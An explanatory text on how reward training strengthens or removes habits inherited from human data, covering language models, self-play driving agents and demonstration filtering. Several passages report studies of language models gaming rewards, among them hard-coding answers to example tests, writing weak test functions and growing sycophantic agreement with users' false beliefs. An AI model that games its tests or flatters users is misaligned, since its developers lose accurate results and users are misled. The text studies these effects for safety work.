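*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a similar return to hacking in two small language models after a phase in which they had solved tasks properly. When the tasks were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, did. The experimenters then capped the number of correct attempts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner in both models when the cap was lower.

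### Testing the forecasts on language models

A driver at a stop sign has roughly two options, but a language model can show the same behaviour in thousands of different responses, each with its own reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extended the odds rule to this case. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, and the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between answers. Let *g* be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the behaviour's rate changes by

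Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β),

with both terms taken over the reference policy's responses. The covariance is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to have a higher exp(r/β). When β is large, the change is close to p(1 − p)Δr/β, where *p* is the base rate, so behaviours near 50% move most. For the stop sign with a gap of +0.05 this approximation gives a rise of 24 points, against the exact 20.

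With a small β, the average gap can give the wrong prediction about whether a habit becomes more common. Suppose a coding agent's solutions with input checks all earn 0.5. Of its solutions without checks, 99% earn 0.4 and 1% earn 1.0. The average gap is −0.094, and at β = 0.5 the unchecked solutions become less common. At β = 0.05, the exponential gives the few high-scoring solutions so much weight that unchecked solutions become far more common, as if the gap were +0.27. A developer should therefore look at the best-rewarded unsafe attempts as well as the average.

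Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for agreement and correction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on those where correction had. This supports the prediction, but picking the best of several answers isn't the same as training on the reward. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before reward training, which fits the theory but doesn't test it prompt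 by prompt.

They also derived the smallest penalty that keeps a behaviour from growing. When the agent has only two actions, this penalty equals the difference in reward between them. In the stop sign example, a penalty of 0.05 would keep the agent at the human rate of 60%. Removing an inherited habit requires a much larger penalty.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied behaviours that a reward changes without referring to them. They used the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Let *s* be the trait score of a response and ω its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of *s* is the old average of ω·s, and ω itself averages 1, so

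change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

If an update makes the responses with a trait more likely, the trait becomes more common, whether or not it caused the reward.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in a control version, each prompt included an answer suggested by "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Training lasted 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight responses per question, and the researchers repeated every version three times. They then gave each model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

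Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with none at all. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brought no extra reward. The models therefore learned to follow suggestions when doing so earned more reward, even though they were never rewarded for following suggestions as such. A reward for arriving quickly could strengthen rolling stops in the same way.

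The sum of the Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every version. This shows that the accounting works, but it isn't a forecast because, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, computing ω requires the updated model. Their second experiment, which came closer to a forecast, tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most levelled off within about five updates, and the initial correlation didn't predict the eventual size of the change.

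Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a real forecast, made for an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. It uses the equation

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where L is the log-odds of a behaviour, π its current rate, and κη a constant for the training recipe. Here *g* stands for the reward gap between the behaviour and its alternatives, in units of the standard deviation within a group of attempts. Reflection AI calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor π(1 − π) is what the softmax gradient gives for two options. It makes rare behaviours slow to change. With the same advantage, a safe action that starts at 1% would take about 66 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 40%. One that starts at 0.01% would take about 6,000 times as long.

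The team estimated π and *g* before training from a few dozen groups of scored attempts, and fitted κη on a single completed run. A related equation for the reward then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several attempts by the starting model. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether faults would grow or shrink under different rewards, and the team used it to design changes to the reward. The faults the team names are stylistic, such as unnecessary formatting, so it is still unclear how well the equation would work for a rare safety hazard.

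For a habit, *g* in the equation has to compare the unsafe action with the safe one, here rolling with stopping. If *g* compares rolling with everything else the car might do, including getting stuck, it can be positive even when rolling and stopping earn the same.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the rate at which a model used a shortcut before training, taken alone, poorly predicted how soon the shortcut would take over. They recorded 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In one setting, a model could earn full reward by writing its own weak test function. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the model used the shortcut in at least half its attempts. Some models that hacked more often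 before training reached onset later than others that hacked less.

Part of the reason is that hacking on one problem made hacking on others more likely. In the second setting, ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the example tests were fairly common at first and plain hard-coding was rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Estimating each problem separately would miss this spread. SimHack therefore learns from earlier runs how an outcome on one problem changes behaviour on the others, then simulates a new run.

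Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator on ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight new training recipes for the larger one. Its forecast of a recipe's median time of onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Estimates from five real runs of each new recipe were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Hacking began sooner when training started with easy problems. It also began sooner with more attempts per problem, probably because the model was then more likely to stumble on the shortcut. When the researchers used the simulator to choose the order of problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. For a developer who can do a few small pilot runs, the simulator is more informative than the odds rule, though the tests covered only two known loopholes and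 one pool of problems.

### Whether reward only strengthens what is already common

The softmax gradient suggests that rare behaviours can hardly overcome the lead of common ones. Zhao and colleagues' results on answer styles partly support this. Reward training nearly always left their models with a single style, usually the most accurate one. An exception was the model that had seen twice as much of a less accurate style in pretraining.

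The odds rule can't explain that case, since the optimum always shifts towards the better-rewarded style. The softmax gradient can explain it if the styles are close enough in accuracy. With 62% of answers in the majority style, 28% in a more accurate style and the other 10% always wrong, the majority style at first gains ground on the more accurate one if it is at least 92% as accurate. But the model that had seen less of the majority style started from a similar split and moved in the opposite direction, so the shares can't fully explain the result. Model size also mattered, since models with 150 million parameters tended to settle on a simple code format, while a model with a billion parameters, trained on the same data, moved to natural language. Raising the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in a second style and left the final accuracy about the same.

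*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in chess. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on worked lines of play, and finally by reward on puzzles. A model earned 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared the probability of each legal move before and after reward training.

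On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it often lifted correct moves from below 5% into the top three. Training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, and did so more often as the puzzles got harder. If reward had sharpened every preference by the same amount, one exponent would have related the old probabilities to the new ones, but that formula fitted only moderately well.

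The size of the reward gap probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Two answer styles can both be right, so the gap between them is small and the starting shares matter a lot. A chess puzzle has one rewarded line, so the gap is as large as it can be. A "nearly absent" move can also still appear often enough for training to reinforce it. A move with a probability of 5% turns up in about a third of groups of eight attempts. A full stop at an empty junction could be much rarer than that.

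Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how rare a behaviour can be in the training data before reward training fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models on 9 million simple text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after two failures the better choice is to switch to the other tool. The researchers varied how often the training games showed that switch. When it appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. At one in 232 or less, none of 90 runs did, and reward training cut the switch's already low probability by between a quarter and a half.

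The best predictor of whether a run would learn to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor because a second success in the same group adds little. For a fixed number of attempts, many small groups therefore worked better than a few large ones. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously looked unlearnable. Continuing a run worked better than restarting it, since a restart discards any progress.

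Learning could also carry over between situations. Most runs learned the switch for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never made the switch during reward training. A driving agent that learned to stop fully at busy junctions might likewise start stopping at empty ones. But these models were tiny and their rules all shared one pattern, so the results are weak evidence about driving agents, and the threshold of 35 groups applies only to this game and training recipe.

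### A triage table

Before training, a developer can sort each habit by its reward gap and by how often the current policy takes the safe action.

| Reward gap (unsafe minus safe) | Attempts regularly include the safe action | Attempts hardly ever include the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The habit grows. Change the reward before training. | The habit stays dominant. Change the reward and add safe demonstrations. |
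| Near zero | The habit stays near its base rate, but a common one may grow and chance can move it either way. Charge for the unsafe action or correct the data. | The habit persists. Add safe demonstrations and charge for the unsafe action. |
| Negative | The habit shrinks. Use the odds rule to check whether the gap is large enough. | The habit may survive for lack of a comparison. Add safe demonstrations first. |

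"Near zero" means small relative to β. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.005 moves a 60% habit only to about 62%. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the gap from ordinary attempts with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 20,000 attempts of each kind. In a simulator, the developer can save the state just before the stop line and run it twice, once with a roll and once with a stop. This removes most of the noise from the rest of the trip.

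The case in the bottom right of the table is easy to overlook because the reward there looks correct. If the developer subtracts 0.30 from the reward for every roll but all eight attempts in a group roll, all eight lose 0.30 and the penalty cancels out of the advantages.

A safe action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one group of eight in 1,250. If the threshold of 35 successful groups held for driving, an agent would need about 44,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts, for a 50% chance of learning to stop, even if every stop scored higher than the rolls in its group. Demonstrations that raised the probability of stopping to 1% would reduce this to about 450 groups, or 3,600 attempts.

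## Deciding whether to start from human behaviour

A developer who finds that people roll through most stop signs could train the agent by reward alone. The agent would inherit no habits from people, but it would start by acting at random and would have to crash to learn things that any driver already knows.

### The safety case for a human start

A policy cloned from human behaviour stays mostly in the situations that people get into, while an untrained policy runs into every hazard within reach, including ones that no person would go near. The cloned policy also succeeds in some of its first attempts, which gives reward training something to reinforce and shortens the dangerous early period.

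This argument holds only if early mistakes do real harm, as they do outside a simulator, and the people being copied avoid the most serious hazards. Drivers nearly always keep out of oncoming traffic, so copying them helps the agent do the same, but it doesn't prevent the agent from rolling through an empty junction, as some drivers do. The agent must also perceive what the people perceived, because a copied action can be dangerous when the agent lacks information they had, a problem known as an imitation gap.

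Robots face a similar problem because their bodies differ from ours. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had a robot learn household tasks, such as loading an oven, from a single video of a person. The person's motion doesn't work unchanged with the robot's arm and gripper, so the robot tries variations. Before each attempt, networks trained in simulation predict whether each possible action will cause a collision, excessive force or a lost grip, and the robot takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. If none looks safe, it returns to an earlier position and tries another way. The human example narrows the search, but much of the safety comes from what the networks learned from simulated failures.

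### When an inherited habit cancels the advantage

A rough calculation shows how many crashes a human start can prevent. Suppose an agent trained from scratch crashes in 20% of its first episodes, and this rate falls to about 37% of its value every 10,000 episodes (a time constant of 10,000). The expected total is the starting rate times the time constant, or 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 crashes. An agent cloned from human behaviour that starts at 1% and improves at the same pace would have 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 crashes, which is 1,900 fewer.

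Now suppose the cloned agent has an unsafe habit that the reward doesn't penalise. It shows the habit in 2% of episodes, while the agent trained from scratch does the same thing in 0.5%. If each unsafe act counts as much as a crash, the cloned agent loses its advantage after

1,900 / (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ 127,000 further episodes.

A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would get there in less than two weeks. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, however.

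| Change to the example | When the clone's advantage is gone |
|---|---|
| None | After 127,000 episodes |
| A crash does 100 times as much harm as the unsafe act | After 12.7 million episodes |
| Both agents train in a simulator | At once, since no early crash hurts anyone |
| The agent trained from scratch learns the same habit from the reward, also at 2% | Never |
| A penalty brings the clone's habit down to 0.5%, with a time constant of 10,000 episodes | Never, since the clone adds only 150 unsafe acts |

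The second row is more realistic than the first for rolling stops, because most of them harm nobody. At 10,000 trips a day, 12.7 million episodes would take about three and a half years. The clone's starting crash rate matters less. If it were 5% instead of 1%, starting from human behaviour would still prevent 1,500 crashes, and the crossover would come after 100,000 episodes.

The example also assumes that both agents eventually stop crashing. If a crash does 100 times the harm of the unsafe act, a lasting difference of 0.015 percentage points in crash rates cancels the whole difference in how often the agents perform the unsafe act. A developer should therefore compare how well the two agents drive after training before considering crashes during training.

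### Learning to play Minecraft

Some tasks are so long that an agent without human examples may never learn them. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) using Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and had to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to collect one log. A policy that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion tries.

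The team gathered about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos didn't record the players' keypresses and mouse movements, so a second network, trained on about 2,000 hours of labelled play, inferred them. The team trained the agent to imitate the players, then trained it by reward for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and the agent earned reward for each item needed along the way.

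| Starting policy | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Clone of the general videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same clone, trained further on videos of early play | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

All the cloned agents in the table trained with a KL penalty. Without it, the early-play clone stopped improving after 100,000 episodes and made only items from the start of the sequence. Baker and colleagues think this agent forgot skills it would need later while it was learning to chop wood, before it could earn reward for them. The KL penalty preserved those skills, and it would also preserve a habit that the reward doesn't penalise.

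The general clone was trained on videos of players smelting iron but never learned to do it by reward, probably because it hardly ever tried. The right-hand column of the triage table covers safe actions with the same problem. The experiment is strong evidence that human examples help with exploration. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because it compared reward and items but did not count accidents.

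The examples can come from a hand-written controller instead of people. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a car boxed in by two slow vehicles in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*. To escape, the car has to brake and drop back before overtaking, which lowers its reward for several steps. In the team's earlier work, agents trained by reward alone could settle for overly cautious driving in such traffic. The team wrote a simple controller that performs the manoeuvre, kept the agent's behaviour close to the controller's early in training, and added the controller's driving to the agent's training data. They report that the agent drove better as a result. Where someone can write such a controller, it helps the agent explore without bringing in human habits.

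### Driving with no human examples

In self-play, an agent learns among copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way, without any recordings of human drivers. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, and one neural network controls them all. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team reports a cost of less than $5 per million km, which comes to under $8,000 for the run.

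Early in training, the agents drove as badly as the safety case predicts. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes to merge. After 100 million training steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 11 months of driving, the agents still left their lanes and crashed. They got through reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 950 years. Nobody could let real cars learn this way, but in the simulator that much experience cost less than $500.

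The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, two of them built from recorded traffic. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and its fault. In a longer simulation, it drove more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, or as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The comparison is biased in the policy's favour because every other road user in the simulation ran the same network, with settings that put safety first.

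The developers still put human knowledge into the reward, which had nine terms, including ones for staying in lane, driving smoothly and not reversing. Like most reinforcement learning, their method discounts later rewards, so an agent may get more reward by running a long red light than by waiting. They limited red lights to ten seconds during training so that careful agents would have no reason to run them.

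Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the approach for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their agents had no penalty for crossing a stop line, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations in a standard simulator. In 62%, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

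The drivers in Omaha also stopped much more often for traffic than for the sign. An agent that ignores stop signs mainly at empty junctions may therefore have copied people, or it may have learned only to avoid collisions. Comparing empty and busy junctions can't separate these causes. Since collision avoidance alone could produce rolling stops, leaving out human data may not get rid of them, which is the "never" case in the fourth row of the first table.

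Sisask and colleagues also found that, in about 16% of 110 red-light violations, the car went around the stop line by using the oncoming lane, where crossing on red carried no penalty. Hardly any human driver would teach it to do this.

Their policies had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and did worse on most measures, so some of these faults might disappear with more training. Gigaflow's policy committed almost no stop-sign violations on the same benchmarks. The reason is unclear, because the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs in one place but describes only a red-light penalty in another.

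### Why self-play can be hard for people to work with

Cars trained together need a shared way of deciding who goes first, but it can differ from the human one. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. This is the opposite of the traffic rule, and a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one case.

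Pedestrians would have similar trouble. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, cut across the pedestrian's path in 15%, and drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian in the other 71%. Passing behind avoids a collision, but the pedestrian can't tell whether the car has seen them.

Agents can also become too used to their training partners. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners in 1,000 difficult scenes with different kinds of surrounding traffic. A self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among vehicles driven by the same kind of policy and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Part of the drop came from the replay, since replayed cars follow their recorded paths and can't react. A rule-based planner's score also fell, from 29.1 to 20.6. But the score of SMART, a model trained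 to imitate human driving, rose from 33.3 to 37.7. The self-play policy's lead over SMART therefore shrank from 26.2 points to 1.1.

### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human driving data it takes to correct this. Earlier work, such as *SPACeR* (2025), had kept self-play close to a large model trained on human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used a model trained to imitate the driving in just 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in total.

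Their agent starts from a random policy rather than from the clone, and learns by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The human data affect how the agent ends up driving but don't make early training safer, because the agent still makes all the early mistakes of an untrained policy.

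The researchers then put each policy in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers.

| Measure | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision that was the agent's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Scenes with any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Scenes in which the agent left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Scenes completed without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
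| Average length of a trip | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

SMART, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The human data also made the remaining crashes less severe. In a separate analysis, the share of collisions with a change of speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the agent left the road more often, so the share of scenes with some failure hardly changed. This is probably still an improvement for people sharing the road, although that depends on how serious the departures were.

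Cornelisse and colleagues give two reasons for the strange driving of pure self-play. First, a reward for arriving safely allows many solutions, including driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and agents that train together can settle on any solution that works among themselves. Second, discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more, whereas people want to arrive on time but seldom try to arrive as soon as physically possible. At the paper's rate of 0.99 per step, with ten steps a second, the reward for arriving is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. If the slower trip never ended in a crash and a faster one crashed halfway when it failed, hurrying would give a higher expected return until it added about ten percentage points to the risk of a crash.

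The method used more human data than the 30 minutes of driving, because the simulator took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the agent caused collisions in 14% of tests, even with the same clone trained on 30 minutes of driving. The agent therefore needs varied places to practise even when there are few recordings of driving.

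The clone also drove poorly. It completed 37% of scenes among replayed human drivers, and even a clone trained on 30 hours of driving completed only 67%. Either clone, used as a starting policy on a real road, would be far from the 1% crash rate in the worked example. Self-play corrected many of the clone's errors, but Cornelisse and colleagues don't yet know how, or how much this depends on the clone's quality.

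Nor do the results show what happens to an inherited habit. The agent's inputs include lanes, road edges and other road users, but no stop signs or traffic lights. The form of the penalty gives some reason for concern. The KL penalty behind the odds rule averages over the actions that the new policy takes, so the policy can drop a human action at limited cost. Cornelisse and colleagues average over the actions the clone would take, and their penalty grows without limit as the policy stops taking one of them. For a single decision, the best policy under such a penalty is

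π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − r(a)),

where τ(a) is the clone's probability of the action, λ is the weight of the penalty, and *c* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the clone rolls through 60% of stop signs and rolling earns a full point less than stopping. With the paper's weight of 0.075, the agent would still roll through about 4%, whereas the odds rule gives two or three in a million. Executing only the most probable action would remove the remaining rolls. Otherwise the developer would need a lower weight or cleaner recordings.

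The tests were all in simulation, and no person drove alongside the agents. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, agents trained with human data caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs. Some of these collisions happened because replayed drivers cut in without leaving the agents room to avoid them.

### Making the choice

The decision depends first on where the agent will train. In a good simulator, early mistakes do almost no harm, so starting from human behaviour is worthwhile only if it makes learning faster or the agent easier for people to predict. On a real road or in a live company account, the harm from early mistakes is usually reason enough to start from human behaviour.

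| Approach | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone people, then train by reward | Fewer early accidents, and progress on tasks too long to learn by chance | Common human habits come with the skills |
| Train by reward alone in a simulator | No inherited habits, and cheap practice in situations that recordings rarely contain | The simulator and reward must cover every important hazard, and people may find the result hard to predict |
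| Train by reward in a simulator, with a penalty for departing from a small human sample | Closer to human conventions, with few recordings to check | No protection during early training, and habits in the sample still influence the agent |

A simulator is good enough here only if it reproduces the hazards in question and looks enough like the real world to the agent. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned from simulated images carried over to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the agent's perception. This makes the second and third approaches more practical for agents that rely on cameras.

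If training has to happen in the real world, the developer should sort the hazards found in the audit into those people avoid and those they accept. Starting from human behaviour makes sense if people avoid the irreversible hazards, such as driving into oncoming traffic or deleting a customer's records. The developer can then penalise the remaining unsafe habits. If people routinely accept the worst hazards too, cloning their behaviour offers little protection, and the agent needs hard limits on what it can do or a safety check before each action, as in SafeMimic.

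Predictability matters most where the agent has to coordinate with people, and there human data can teach what a reward often can't. Sisask and colleagues couldn't find a general way to compute whether a car had yielded properly, so they suggest learning it from people. A full stop is much easier to define, so a company with a good simulator could penalise rolling stops directly and use a small sample of human driving to teach merging and giving way. Without a simulator, it would do better to train the agent to imitate human drivers first, then include the penalty from the start of reward training.

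Developers of coding agents have less choice, because these agents can't do without human text. The developers can still decide which human examples to use in later training. Agents that use a computer also have to start from human data, but they can practise in disposable copies of the software, where a careless click does no damage.

A small sample is also easier to check in full. One person could watch 200 nine-second clips in an afternoon and replace any that show a rolling stop, but nobody could do that with the 70,000 hours of video used to train the Minecraft agent.

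## Correcting the human data before reward training

A developer can change the recordings of human behaviour before the agent learns to copy them. This helps most when the habit doesn't affect the reward, or when an agent trained on the unchanged recordings would almost never take the safe action, because reward training alone is unlikely to correct the habit in either case. If the unsafe action earns more reward, clean data only delay the habit, and the developer has to change the reward too.

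The amount of correction needed depends on which of these problems the developer has. If the agent earns more reward for stopping, it may be enough to raise the share of recorded stops to 1%. If the reward is the same either way, an agent trained on that data will keep rolling through 99% of signs, so the developer has to correct the habit entirely through the data.

### The effect on the base rate

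An audit of the recordings might produce these counts for 1,000 approaches.

| Situation | Rolls | Stops | Share that rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty junction, dry road | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Empty junction, snow | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Crossing traffic | 80 | 300 | 21% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |

In this example, an automatic checker finds 90% of the rolls in each situation and never flags a stop, so it flags 540 clips and misses 60. The next table shows the share of rolls in the data after each possible correction. A policy that fits every situation separately would roll at the same rate. The last column applies the odds rule for a reward that makes rolling worth 0.05 more than stopping, with a KL weight of 0.05, which multiplies the odds of rolling by 2.72.

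| What the developer does with the flagged clips | All approaches | Empty, dry | Empty, snow | Empty, dry, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 83% | 100% | 93% |
| Drops them | 13% | 33% | 100% | 58% |
| Gives them a tenth of the weight | 22% | 49% | 100% | 72% |
| Relabels them as stops | 6% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| Keeps them and adds one new stop for each | 39% | 48% | 53% | 71% |
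| Labels them careless and asks the agent for careful driving | 13% | 33% | 100% | 58% |

The checker misses only one roll in ten, but rolls still make up a third of the dry-road clips that remain, because so few drivers stopped on dry roads. An agent that always takes its most probable action would stop at every dry junction after any of the five corrections. After reward training for speed, it would roll through all of them again unless the developer had relabelled the clips.

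The last column also assumes that the developer uses the corrected clone as the reference policy. If the reference policy was trained on the original recordings instead, the KL penalty pulls the agent back towards the old habit.

### Dropping and down-weighting

Dropping flawed demonstrations is the simplest correction, since it needs only a checker and another training run. When this fails, it is usually because the remaining data are too few or too narrow. In *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walking robots on a few excellent demonstrations, with or without a larger number of flawed ones. The robots did better with the flawed demonstrations included in 23 of 24 comparisons.

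Choosing which demonstrations to drop is also difficult. *CUPID* (2025), a study of data selection for robots, found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing demonstrations at random. Its method estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the trained policy's success when the robot acts. For a driving agent, this method would remove demonstrations of rolling stops only if the measure of success penalized them.

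Down-weighting keeps a flagged clip but multiplies its training loss by a number below 1. With a perfect checker, the odds of rolling fall by the same factor. Reducing the chance of rolling from 60% to 1% would require a weight of about 1/150, which is hardly different from dropping the clips. Down-weighting is more useful when the developer is unsure which clips are unsafe, since a doubtful clip can keep part of its influence.

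Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, learn such weights from a few known violations. Their algorithm receives 50 trajectories that break a safety rule and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. A network gives each action a cost between 0 and 1. Training compares random groups of trajectories and pushes the average total cost of the known violations above that of the unlabelled group. Each unlabelled trajectory then gets the weight

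w = exp(−C / h),

where C is its total predicted cost and *h* controls how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises.

The comparison works because an unlabelled group usually contains some safe behaviour. If 40% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a random group of eight includes at least one safe trajectory 98% of the time. Every driver rolled at the snowy junctions, so the algorithm would have no safe driving there to compare with the rolls.

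Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, such as running fast without breaking a speed limit. Plain cloning of the mixed data copied the violations. SafeMIL gave the safest policy in four tasks and was competitive in the other two. The experiment used only trajectories from the safest and least safe quarters of the original data, so real recordings would be harder to separate.

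### What filtering can destroy

Filtering often removes recovery behaviour, because people recover only after something has gone wrong. *SCIZOR* (2025) gives the example of a robot that misses an object and then picks it up on the second try. Deleting the whole demonstration would remove the recovery along with the miss, so the method filters individual steps. For driving, a developer could likewise remove the seconds around the stop line and keep the rest of the trip.

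Human demonstrations rarely show recovery from a mistake, even before filtering. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. An agent trained on the filtered data may never have seen anyone correct a mistake, and its own small errors are then more likely to grow.

Filtering can also remove every example of a rare situation if the developer recorded only careless people in it. All 20 drivers at the snowy junctions rolled through without stopping, so a perfect filter would delete all 20 clips and leave no data on braking and steering at a junction in snow. The agent might still stop there because it stops elsewhere, or it might brake as if the road were dry. Before deleting any clips, a developer should count how many would remain for each situation.

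Filtering can also remove the examples that show what a hazard looks like. Cloning alone doesn't teach an agent that a near miss is bad, but the developer needs clips of near misses to train a checker or a cost function, as Burnwal and colleagues do with their 50 violations. It makes sense to remove flagged clips from the cloning data and keep them, with their labels, for that training.

### Relabelling and adding safe examples

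Relabelling keeps the situation and replaces the unsafe action with the safe one, which is why it does best in the table, including on snow. However, the rest of the recording still follows from the original action. If the label at the stop line changes from "roll" to "stop", the next frame still shows the car moving through the junction, so the developer needs a simulator or a planner to generate what would have happened instead. Code is easier to relabel, because a programmer or another model can insert the missing input check and rerun the tests.

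Corrections to the human data can also be wrong. Some browser warnings are false alarms, so changing every click on "Continue" to "Go back" would teach a computer-use agent to abandon legitimate tasks.

Wang and colleagues correct flawed demonstrations automatically. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the few excellent demonstrations. They add enough noise to a flawed demonstration to hide the error, and the network reconstructs a clean version. Too little noise leaves the error in place, while too much erases the original situation and produces a generic copy of the excellent examples.

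Cloning the corrected demonstrations gave the best result in 20 of 24 simulated tests. In three tests, two of them with the mildest flaws, it did worse than cloning all the uncorrected demonstrations, so correction can damage demonstrations that were nearly good. In a test with ten human demonstrations of moving a nut with a robot arm, the success rate rose from 76% to 86%, but with only 50 attempts, a difference of that size could be chance.

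These experiments concern actions, but measured performance, not safety. The flaws in their data came from random noise, partly trained agents and, in the last test, ordinary human clumsiness. A method designed to remove disturbances might not remove a rolling stop, because it is a smooth, deliberate action that many drivers perform in the same way.

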